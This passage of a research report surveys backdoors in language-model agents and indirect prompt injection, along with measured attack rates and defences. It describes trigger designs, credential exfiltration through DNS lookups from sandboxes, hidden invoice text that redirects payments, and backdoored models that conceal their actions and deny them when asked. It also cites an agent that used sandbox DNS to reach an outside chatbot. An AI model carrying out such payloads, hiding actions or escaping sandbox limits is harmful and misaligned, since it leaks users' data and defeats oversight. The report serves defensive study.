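| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

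The study's main reported success rate is 96.2%. The backdoor remained intact after 12 to 22 steps of clean training, which is too few to show what longer training would do.

Syros and colleagues, like Boisvert and colleagues, emphasise that a backdoored model can outperform the original. On these averages, only the 4B model on TerminalBench-Lite does so. The 9B model also beats its original there if runs that exceeded the time limit are left out. The original models had no extra reinforcement learning, so a clean model with the same extra training might have outscored the backdoored one.

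#### Moving between harnesses

The poisoned examples all came from Claude Code. In a further set of tests in Claude Code, the command-leaking attack succeeded in 97.0% of cases for the 4B model and 91.0% for the 9B model. Without further training, it succeeded in 74.0% and 77.0% of cases in Pi, an open-source harness, and in 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex.

Syros and colleagues think the larger drop in Codex comes from its different format for shell commands. Transfer also varied greatly between repositories. In one repository, the 4B model's success rate was 100% in Claude Code and 0% in the other two harnesses.

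The attacker can also restrict a backdoor to one harness. In another experiment, the payload required both the string and a particular Claude Code tool in the list of available tools. With that tool listed, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of cases for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. When the researchers removed the tool or ran the models in Pi, the string never produced the payload. A company could therefore miss such a backdoor if it tested a checkpoint in a different harness from the one it uses at work, or in the same harness with a different set of tools.

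### Back-Reveal: a question on a chosen subject

A user can also activate a backdoor by asking about a certain subject. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes one such attack, Back-Reveal, in which the attacker publishes a specialised assistant, for example for livestreamers or for people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. The trigger is a combination of one to five words common in that field, and a question activates the backdoor if it contains all of them in any order. The assistant's advertised speciality attracts people who will ask such questions.

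The agent then reads what its memory tool has stored about the user, such as a name, location and contact details. It runs a normal web search and, in the same step, sends a request with the user's data in the URL to a server that the attacker has disguised as a documentation service. The user still gets a helpful answer.

This attack requires an agent that stores personal data and can contact arbitrary outside addresses. Zhang and Pei argue that this combination is common among agents that people run themselves with downloaded models.

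They tested three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters in three fields, the third being education. For each field, they trained the models on 125,000 examples containing triggers, mixed with clean examples. They counted an attack as successful if the model issued a request to read the memory and then a request to the attacker's server. The tools ran in a sandbox with invented user data. The table gives the range across models and, for activation, also across fields.

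| Words in the trigger | Activation on questions with the trigger | False activation on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers were better on both measures, but they require a user to mention more words in one question. The activation rates do not measure how often real users would do that.

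The false activation rates were measured on 5,000 general-purpose questions. A harder test would use questions from the same field as the trigger that contain only some of the trigger words. For instance, a carer's question about medication looks much more like a triggering question than a request for a recipe does. False activations may therefore be more common among the people the attacker designed the model for.

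The backdoor had little effect on scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark that grades answers in multi-turn chats. All three models lost 0.07 points, or about 0.9% of their original scores. This suggests that ordinary conversation would not expose the attack, but it is little evidence of whether the models could still use tools as well as before.

#### How much could leak over a conversation

The attacker's server can also send back text that leads the model to ask the user for more information. In Zhang and Pei's design, this text contains further trigger words, so the backdoor can activate again even if the user's next message has none. They tested such text against systems that rank and filter search results before the model reads them. The text got through 86.7% of the time when the filter was NeMo Guardrails and 81.2% of the time when it was LLM Guard.

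Zhang and Pei calculated the total leakage from these rates and did not observe it in conversations with users. They imagined a profile with ten items of personal data, of which each successful turn leaks two. If $c$ is the chance that the user continues and the trigger remains in the context, their formula for the expected leakage after $T$ turns is:

$$p = c \times 0.97 \times p_{\text{deliver}}, \qquad E[\text{items leaked}] \approx \min\left(2\sum_{t=1}^{T}p^t,\ 10\right)$$

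Here, 0.97 is the average activation rate for triggers of two or three words, and $p_{\text{deliver}}$ is the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model. Zhang and Pei report about 7.8 leaked items after five turns if users always continue, about 2.6 if they continue half the time, and 0.8 if they continue a quarter of the time.

The formula does not produce these figures. With the measured delivery rates, it gives 5.2 to 6.5 items when users always continue, and 1.3 to 1.5 when they continue half the time. The formula assumes that one failed turn ends the leak. If later turns could still succeed, the total would be close to the reported 7.8 when users always continue, but about 3.9 when they continue half the time. The calculation supports the claim that leakage depends heavily on the user's cooperation, but the exact totals are unreliable.

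### Chain-of-Trigger: several observations in order

A backdoor can also require a series of triggers. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained shopping agents to buy the most expensive item in a simulated online shop. The chain begins with a rare token in the user's request. The agent's first malicious action takes it to a page containing the second trigger, and its next action leads to the third. The agent also learns to go back and resume the user's task if an expected trigger is missing or out of order.

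The attacker finds the later triggers by exploring the shop in advance and does not have to plant anything on its pages, but must get the first token into the user's request. Qiu and colleagues assume that the attacker writes this request, which starts the chain. That assumption would fit a dishonest service provider that can alter what its customers send, but not someone who only uploads a checkpoint.

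In tests on 393 recorded sequences of actions, when the full chain was present, four text models took the malicious action 95% to 100% of the time at each step. With only part of the chain, the rate was at most 4%. The results for a fifth model, which also processes images, are inconsistent, with a success rate at the third step of 100% in one set of figures and 75% in a more detailed breakdown.

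Qiu and colleagues also report that the backdoor made agents better at their normal work. The table shows task scores in the ordinary shop and in a version where the shop's first response was empty.

| Model | Ordinary shop: original | Ordinary shop: clean fine-tuning | Ordinary shop: backdoored | Empty first response: clean fine-tuning | Empty first response: backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
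| AgentLM-7B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The backdoored version beat clean fine-tuning only for AgentLM and AgentEvol, which other developers had already trained for this shop. The poisoned data probably helped because it included many examples of recovering from unexpected pages. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the recovery examples without the malicious ones, so it cannot show that the backdoor itself helped.

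### Triggers that require no particular input

A date is a convenient trigger for an attacker who has no access to the victim. The backdoor can activate in many places at once, as long as the agent learns the date from its context or a tool. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes an example called SilentCall, by Pallakonda and colleagues. Its agents behave normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, they still make the legitimate tool call but add a second one that sends out login credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in the visible answer.

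A company that tests such a model before the chosen year will see nothing unusual unless it changes the date used in the test. By the time the backdoor activates, the model may have worked without incident for months. However, the attacker cannot change the activation date once the checkpoint is public.

Haryati and Zychlinski, who work at the software security company JFrog, trained Qwen3-8B to attack on the first turn of any conversation in which it has a tool for running shell commands. The attack doesn't depend on the date or on what the user asks. In one example, the user asked about the capital of France, and the agent sent out a secret before answering correctly. Training took about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max computer.

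The payload reads a secret, such as an access key, from the environment where the agent's commands run. It then sends the secret out through DNS, the system that looks up the network address for a domain name. Many sandboxes block other internet traffic but still allow these lookups. The attacker can hide the secret in the names that the agent looks up and read it on a server that receives the queries.

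Haryati and Zychlinski tested five tool-call formats in nine sandbox set-ups each. The model behaved as they expected in all 45 cases, but the secret was meant to leave the sandbox in only 25 of them, so this is not an attack success rate of 100%. In 15 others, the command ran but had no secret to send or no means of sending it. In the remaining five, there was no shell tool and the model did nothing. Before this training, the model never attempted the sequence in 24 comparable cases.

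They then blocked all outside traffic except DNS lookups and tested the five formats again, along with one the model had not seen in training. They recovered the secret from the lookup records in five of the six trials. When the DNS server accepted only approved domains, the secret no longer left the network.

The model ran the payload even when its system prompt forbade start-up commands or uninvited tool use. The researchers wrote four such prompts and tried each with the five trained formats, and the payload ran in all 20 trials. In ten further trials, they asked the model directly what commands it had run, and it never disclosed them.

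These tests covered one model, one harness and six opening questions. The trigger also depended on how the model received its list of tools, so not every agent with a shell would activate it. When the harness passed the list through a separate field, the model attacked even with no system prompt. When the prompt itself had to describe the tools, the model attacked only if the description matched a format it recognised.

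A backdoor that needs no outside signal is the easiest type for an attacker to use, but it may also be the easiest to expose. Testing the model as a plain chatbot would reveal nothing, but a tester who gave it a shell tool and recorded its commands could see the payload on the first turn, without guessing a trigger string, subject or date.

### Conditional flaws that nobody is known to have planted

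A model may also behave worse under certain conditions even if no attacker planned it. In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike reported such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Its researchers asked the model to write code and added irrelevant political or geographical details to the requests. The model produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers without these details, and in 27.2% when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

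This differs from the backdoors above, where the payload almost never appears without the trigger and is very common with it. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote vulnerable code with or without the sensitive detail, which raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply with Chinese political rules might have had the side effect of leading it to associate certain subjects with undesirable behaviour. It did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the flaw.

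That would resemble emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Deliberate poisoning remains possible in principle, but an increase in vulnerable code is not enough to identify its cause.

An action that looks like a typical payload can have an innocent cause. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which a research agent with no malicious training found that its sandbox still allowed DNS lookups and used them to consult an outside chatbot.

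## How web pages and documents can redirect a sound model

Even if the wholesaler had built its invoice agent on a model without a backdoor, an outsider could try to redirect the agent by giving it something to read. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this attack, which they called indirect prompt injection, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 study of applications that combine a language model with outside content.

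### From a hidden passage to a payment

Suppose a fraudster emails the accounts inbox an invoice in the name of a real supplier. The PDF looks normal on screen but contains a request, in tiny white text on a white background, to pay a new bank account. When the agent opens the attachment, a tool extracts the text. Simple extraction software copies the characters but discards their size and colour, so the hidden request appears as an ordinary sentence between the list of goods and the total.

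The harness adds this text to the context as a tool result. If the model follows the hidden passage, its next tool call prepares a payment to the fraudster's account, and the harness runs the call. In the afternoon, the clerk sees one more payment in the batch, under a familiar supplier's name.

The attack can fail if the extraction software leaves out hidden text, the model does not act on the passage, or the payment tool rejects an account that does not match the supplier's record.

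A model that stopped work whenever it found suspicious text would prevent the fraud, but it would also leave real invoices unpaid. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to distinguish prompt injection from a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, the user makes the harmful request, and the model only has to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the document. The paper therefore separately measures how often an agent carries out the attacker's task and how often it completes the user's.

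#### What text extraction changes

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested how a page's format affects the attack. They took 100 different injections they had found on real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which gave 5,200 runs, and they checked each answer by hand. The table shows how often the model followed the injection and how often the run failed altogether.

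| What the model received | Followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The full HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The raw server response, including its headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most of the injections were invisible to human visitors. In HTML, the model can see that a sentence is in a comment or hidden by a style, but plain text removes these clues. Some runs failed because HTML pages and raw responses were too long for some models, but these failures do not explain the whole difference. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%.

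The 3.9% plain-text rate presumably understates how often models follow injections that reach them, because removing the HTML also removes any injection stored in a header or a comment. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the injection in 8.0% of plain-text runs. In six runs, a model warned about the planted instruction but still obeyed it. The models had no tools, so the test measured distorted summaries, not harmful actions.

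### Other places an agent can read instructions

The same attack works through any text that enters the model's context. The table compares five such channels, with entries inferred from how agents load content rather than measured.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What is particular to it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, contributors and commenters | The attacker usually cannot choose which agent visits |
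| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The attacker chooses the victim and can try again |
| Document | Anyone who can get a file to the user | Extraction can expose text that a human reader cannot see |
| Code repository | Contributors and, on many public projects, anyone who reports a problem | The agents that read it can often run shell commands |
| Tool description | Whoever maintains the tool | The text is in the context before the agent reads anything else |

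Besides code, programming agents read installation instructions, comments in files and reports from users. In *PromptPwnd* (2025), Daelman reported prompt injection vulnerabilities where developers had added AI agents to the automated jobs that GitHub Actions runs for a repository.

A tool description is a short text stating what a tool does and when the model should use it. Users rarely read it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker can use this text to influence which tool an agent selects. If the wholesaler connected a currency converter from an unknown developer, the converter's description would be in the model's context for every invoice, even those that needed no conversion.

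### How common attempts are

Khodayari and Acharya collected their injections by searching about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches, but many were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an attack to explain it. Automatic grouping and manual checks left 12,075 real injections on 285 hosts. These appeared on 9,676 pages, roughly one in every 124,000 pages searched.

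Site owners had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had posted, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time.

Searches of two more services, Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the main purposes. Khodayari and Acharya could assign an injection to more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total.

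| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt an AI system's output, for example with random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots, for example by asking for a telltale reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the agent's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
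| Run commands, including destructive ones | 157 | 24 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Commands and theft account for about 1% of the injections. Most of the rest come from a dispute over whether AI systems may collect a site's content, and many of the site owners involved would see themselves as defenders. Fifty-four templates cover 95% of the injections.

These counts are a lower limit. A search for known English phrases misses unusual wording, other languages, text inside images, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, and it does not cover email, the channel that matters most to the wholesaler.

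Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also searched Common Crawl for known phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each passage, and researchers reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, such as a request to change the assistant's tone, and harmless guidance about what a summary should include. Other sites tried to promote a business in AI search results or to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

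Google classed attempts to steal data or delete a user's files as malicious, and reported that they increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. Most of these attempts looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced methods researchers had already published.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes attempts at payment fraud found by researchers at the security company Forcepoint. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction and instructions for an agent that could make payments. Another tried to direct payments to a donation link. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tools.

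All these findings concern attempted attacks, since a scan can find a planted instruction but cannot show whether any agent obeyed it or anyone lost money. Evidence that an attack can succeed against a commercial product comes from individual cases such as EchoLeak, a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot.

### How often current models give way

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker adapts after a failure, and whether the test includes safeguards outside the model. Rates from different tests therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

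The widest comparison on a single test comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It uses a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, and reports how often at least one of 15 injection attempts succeeded. The table takes the Opus 4.8 figure from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and the other figures from those quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

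| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

An outside company built the test, but Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own models ranked first. A limit of 15 attempts also does not show whether the attacker learned from each failure.

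A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had carried that same chance at each attempt, about 38% of scenarios would have given way within 15:

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{15} \approx 0.38$$

The measured rate was 20.0%, so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios. An agent that works in one of those scenarios faces an above-average risk.

Anthropic also tests its models as browser agents, in 129 scenarios. VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.8 card reported that a single attempt by an adaptive attacker succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards. With Anthropic's safeguards, the rate fell to 0.5%. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 later reached 0% across the 129 scenarios. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%.

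Prompt injection can be much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. Without safeguards, a single attempt against an Opus 4.6 agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to figures VentureBeat took from the older model's February 2026 system card. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A company therefore cannot apply a rate measured on programming to an agent that reads invoices.

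VentureBeat found only one prompt injection result in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. The test measured resistance to known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking (higher is better). Because the test used known attacks, the score does not show how well the model would resist attacks adapted to it.

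In Khodayari and Acharya's summarisation test, which no model developer controlled, closed-source models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%). Each injection was a fixed text already present on a website, so the test measures how these models handle what is on the web today, not how they would handle a determined attacker.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, matched or improved on Opus 5 in every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). According to the same card, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of agents. A model can therefore become more resistant to instructions hidden in documents while becoming less willing to refuse malicious users.

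### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

The most direct defence is instruction-hierarchy training. StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025), teaches a model by imitation. The developer takes a task with clean data and a good response, inserts an injection into the data, and trains the model to give the same response as before. He and colleagues write this objective for an agent that takes several steps. In the notation used earlier, it is:

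$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \log p_\theta(a_k \mid c'_k)\right]$$

Here, $a_k$ is the action the original model took at step $k$ on clean data, and $c'_k$ is the same context with the injection added. The term $p_\theta(a_k \mid c'_k)$ is the probability the model being trained gives to that action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. Training reduces $\mathcal{L}$ by making the clean action more likely even when the injection is present. For the invoice agent, the clean action would be a payment to the account in the supplier's record.

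SecAlign, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), also trains the model on responses it should avoid. It pairs each contaminated input with two responses, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second.

Both methods rely on injections written by hand or produced from templates, so the model may learn to resist those patterns without learning the general rule. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation of why models ignore standard injections. Both methods also assume that nobody has tampered with the model, since a backdoor can defeat the training.

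Developers can also use an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks incoming text for planted instructions before it reaches the main model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes such filters at Anthropic and Microsoft. Microsoft combines its filter, Prompt Shields, with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it.

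A classifier may miss an injection with unfamiliar wording or raise an alarm over harmless text. In their scan, Google's researchers found that most simple phrase matches were false alarms from educational material about prompt injection. A correct alarm can also cause trouble if the classifier discards the whole document. If someone had altered a genuine invoice to include an injection, the wholesaler would avoid a fraudulent payment, but the agent could no longer process the invoice.

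### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can find out which defence a company uses and change the text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks in this way to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates close to zero.

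*PISmith* (2026) shows how an attacker can automate the process by training a language model to write injections and rewarding it each time one works. Against GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI had trained to resist prompt injection, every fixed attack failed, while PISmith reached a 95% success rate. PISmith had up to ten attempts per task and the fixed attacks had one, but extra attempts would not help an attack that never works. According to He and colleagues, PISmith and an earlier tool called RL-Hammer also achieve high success rates against a model hardened with Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign.

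Developers can use the same tools for defence. In adversarial training, they attack their own model, collect the injections that work and train the model to resist them. A tool that finds more successful attacks seems likely to produce a stronger defence, and He and colleagues tested whether it does.

They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They trained each model on each collection of injections, once by imitation, as in the formula above, and once by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the injection.

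They then tested the models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not in the training. One was a fixed text, and the other two rewrote the injection over about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best, and the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed without an attack. Before this training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama-8B completed 40.2%.

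| Model and training | Attack success: RL-Hammer collection | Attack success: PISmith collection | Ordinary tasks: RL-Hammer collection | Ordinary tasks: PISmith collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

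PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 that the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. For Llama-8B, the collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections. The results show that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but four comparisons are too few to show that it usually produces a worse one.

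Training by imitation gave the lowest attack rates, but Llama-8B then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Some of its apparent resistance may come from completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

He and colleagues think repetition explains much of the difference between the collections. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool met this requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

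To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked. They grouped the descriptions into basic strategies and measured how well the strategies explained unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the early stages. These results support the explanation, although another language model assigned the scores.

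The PIPETTE system gives the attack tool an extra reward for successful injections that known strategies do not explain. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. The agent receives feedback on individual words of its output as well as on the final result, which helps it learn where it went wrong.

On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training, so PIPETTE avoids much of the loss in usefulness.

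### Whether a lower rate is enough

These results are relevant to David C's argument, made for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that prompt injection may never be completely fixed and that designers should plan for the model to be fooled.

Developers largely accept that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI acknowledged this in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against its browser extension 1% of the time, a rate PYMNTS described as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. Developers argue that lower rates still prevent harm. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison (2026) quotes, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than any of its benchmark scores. Schneier writes that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that models are getting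 much better at blocking specific attacks.

How much a lower rate helps depends on how cheaply an attacker can try again. Suppose each fraudulent invoice had an independent 0.5% chance of redirecting the wholesaler's agent. A fraudster who sent one would almost certainly fail. One who sent 100 different versions would have a 39% chance of at least one success:

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 0.39$$

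In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and a hundred suspicious invoices might attract attention. But if the model is publicly available, the fraudster could also test invoices on a copy and send the wholesaler only the version that worked.

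## What happens when a backdoor and prompt injection are combined

A fraudster who tests invoices on a copy of the model still has to find wording that works. Someone who has tampered with the model's training can skip that search by teaching the model to obey any planted instruction that carries a secret mark. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination with an attack designed to defeat StruQ and SecAlign, two training defences developed by other researchers.

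### A model that obeys marked instructions

Many backdoors have a fixed payload, such as a particular command. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the payload is obedience. Let $s$ be the user's instruction and $s^j$ the one that an attacker has injected into the data. $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of inputs whose data contains both an injected instruction and the trigger. If $r(\cdot)$ stands for a proper answer to an instruction, the attacker wants the model $M$ to meet two conditions:

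$$x \in \mathcal{X}_t \Rightarrow M(x) = r(s^j), \qquad x \notin \mathcal{X}_t \Rightarrow M(x) = r(s)$$

Combining a backdoor with prompt injection lets an attacker decide, long after training, what the model should do, by writing a new instruction and adding the trigger. The attacker has no control over how the developer trains or runs the model, and only needs to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, for instance by publishing a dataset or working as a paid labeller.

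Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on 100,000 instruction-answer pairs. They poisoned 2% of these by adding a second, harmless instruction marked with the trigger and replacing the original answer with an answer to the added instruction. They then trained each model further with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 examples, as a developer might to defend against prompt injection.

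The test had four tasks. In two of them, 500 documents contained an instruction to output a phishing link or to write an advertisement. The third used 160 simple questions to test whether the models would obey marked instructions of any kind. In the fourth, the system prompt contained a secret along with an instruction not to reveal it, and the injected text in 208 samples was an instruction to reveal it. The table shows success rates after SecAlign training. The ordinary attack combines several known injection techniques but has no trigger.

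| Task and attack | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phishing link, with trigger | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Advertisement, ordinary | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Advertisement, with trigger | 100.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Simple question, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Simple question, with trigger | 99.4% | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Secret, ordinary | 8.2% | 51.9% | 4.3% |
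| Secret, with trigger | 60.6% | 63.5% | 59.1% |

On the phishing task, SecAlign stopped the ordinary attack completely, but the models still obeyed about 98% of the marked instructions. The trigger was less effective when the model had to break an explicit rule in its system prompt. On that task, it raised the attack success rate on Mistral-7B by only about 12 percentage points, because SecAlign had left the model open to ordinary attacks. Mistral-7B also resisted half of the marked advertisement instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because SecAlign's training examples happened to resemble them.

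These rates are the share of attacks in which the model's text response contained the answer to the injected instruction. The models had no tools, so the study does not show how often an agent would turn a marked instruction into a valid tool call, let alone a series of them. It also covers no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

The backdoor weakened when less of the training data was poisoned. On the phishing task with Qwen2-7B, a poison rate of 0.5% worked about as well as 2%. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, the attack success rate fell to around 70%, and StruQ reduced it further to about 7%. It is unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples caused the drop, because the size of the training set stayed the same. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more for other backdoors.

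### Why later training can miss the backdoor

SecAlign's training examples contain injected instructions, but none includes the attacker's trigger, because the developer does not know what it is. The rule "ignore instructions in a document unless they include the trigger" therefore fits both the poisoned data and the defensive data. A model that has learned this rule can do well in SecAlign training and still follow injected instructions that include the trigger.

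In symbols, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the defensive training set and $\ell_\theta(x)$ the loss on one example. Training reduces the average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \ell_\theta(x), \qquad \mathcal{H} \cap \mathcal{X}_t = \varnothing$$

Inputs with the trigger never enter the sum. Two models that behave identically on $\mathcal{H}$ have the same loss, even if only one of them has a backdoor. Training may still damage the backdoor by accident, since both behaviours depend on the same weights. For a small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the loss on clean data, $\mathcal{L}_c$, the loss on the backdoor behaviour, $\mathcal{L}_b$, changes by approximately

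$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_b \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_c$$

Each gradient, written $\nabla$, points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions and gradually erases it when they point in opposite directions. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) argues that an attacker can choose a trigger that aligns the gradients, so that the victim's own fine-tuning preserves the backdoor, assuming this fine-tuning keeps the model good at its clean task.

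Boisvert and colleagues found that further training on clean tasks barely weakened a backdoor. They took a customer-service agent trained on traces of which 5% were poisoned and used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes through these tasks, the agent completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%. It still leaked data in 99.6% of tasks with the trigger, compared with 99.7% before.

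Training against injections can also leave gaps in a sound model. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B on 2,002 paired episodes from AgentDojo, with real tool calls. The training had cut the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to 0%, but injections that told the agent to wait for a harmless user message before acting still succeeded 11.8% of the time. The original training had not covered cases where the planted instruction was already in the conversation history and was activated by a message from a user the model was supposed to trust.

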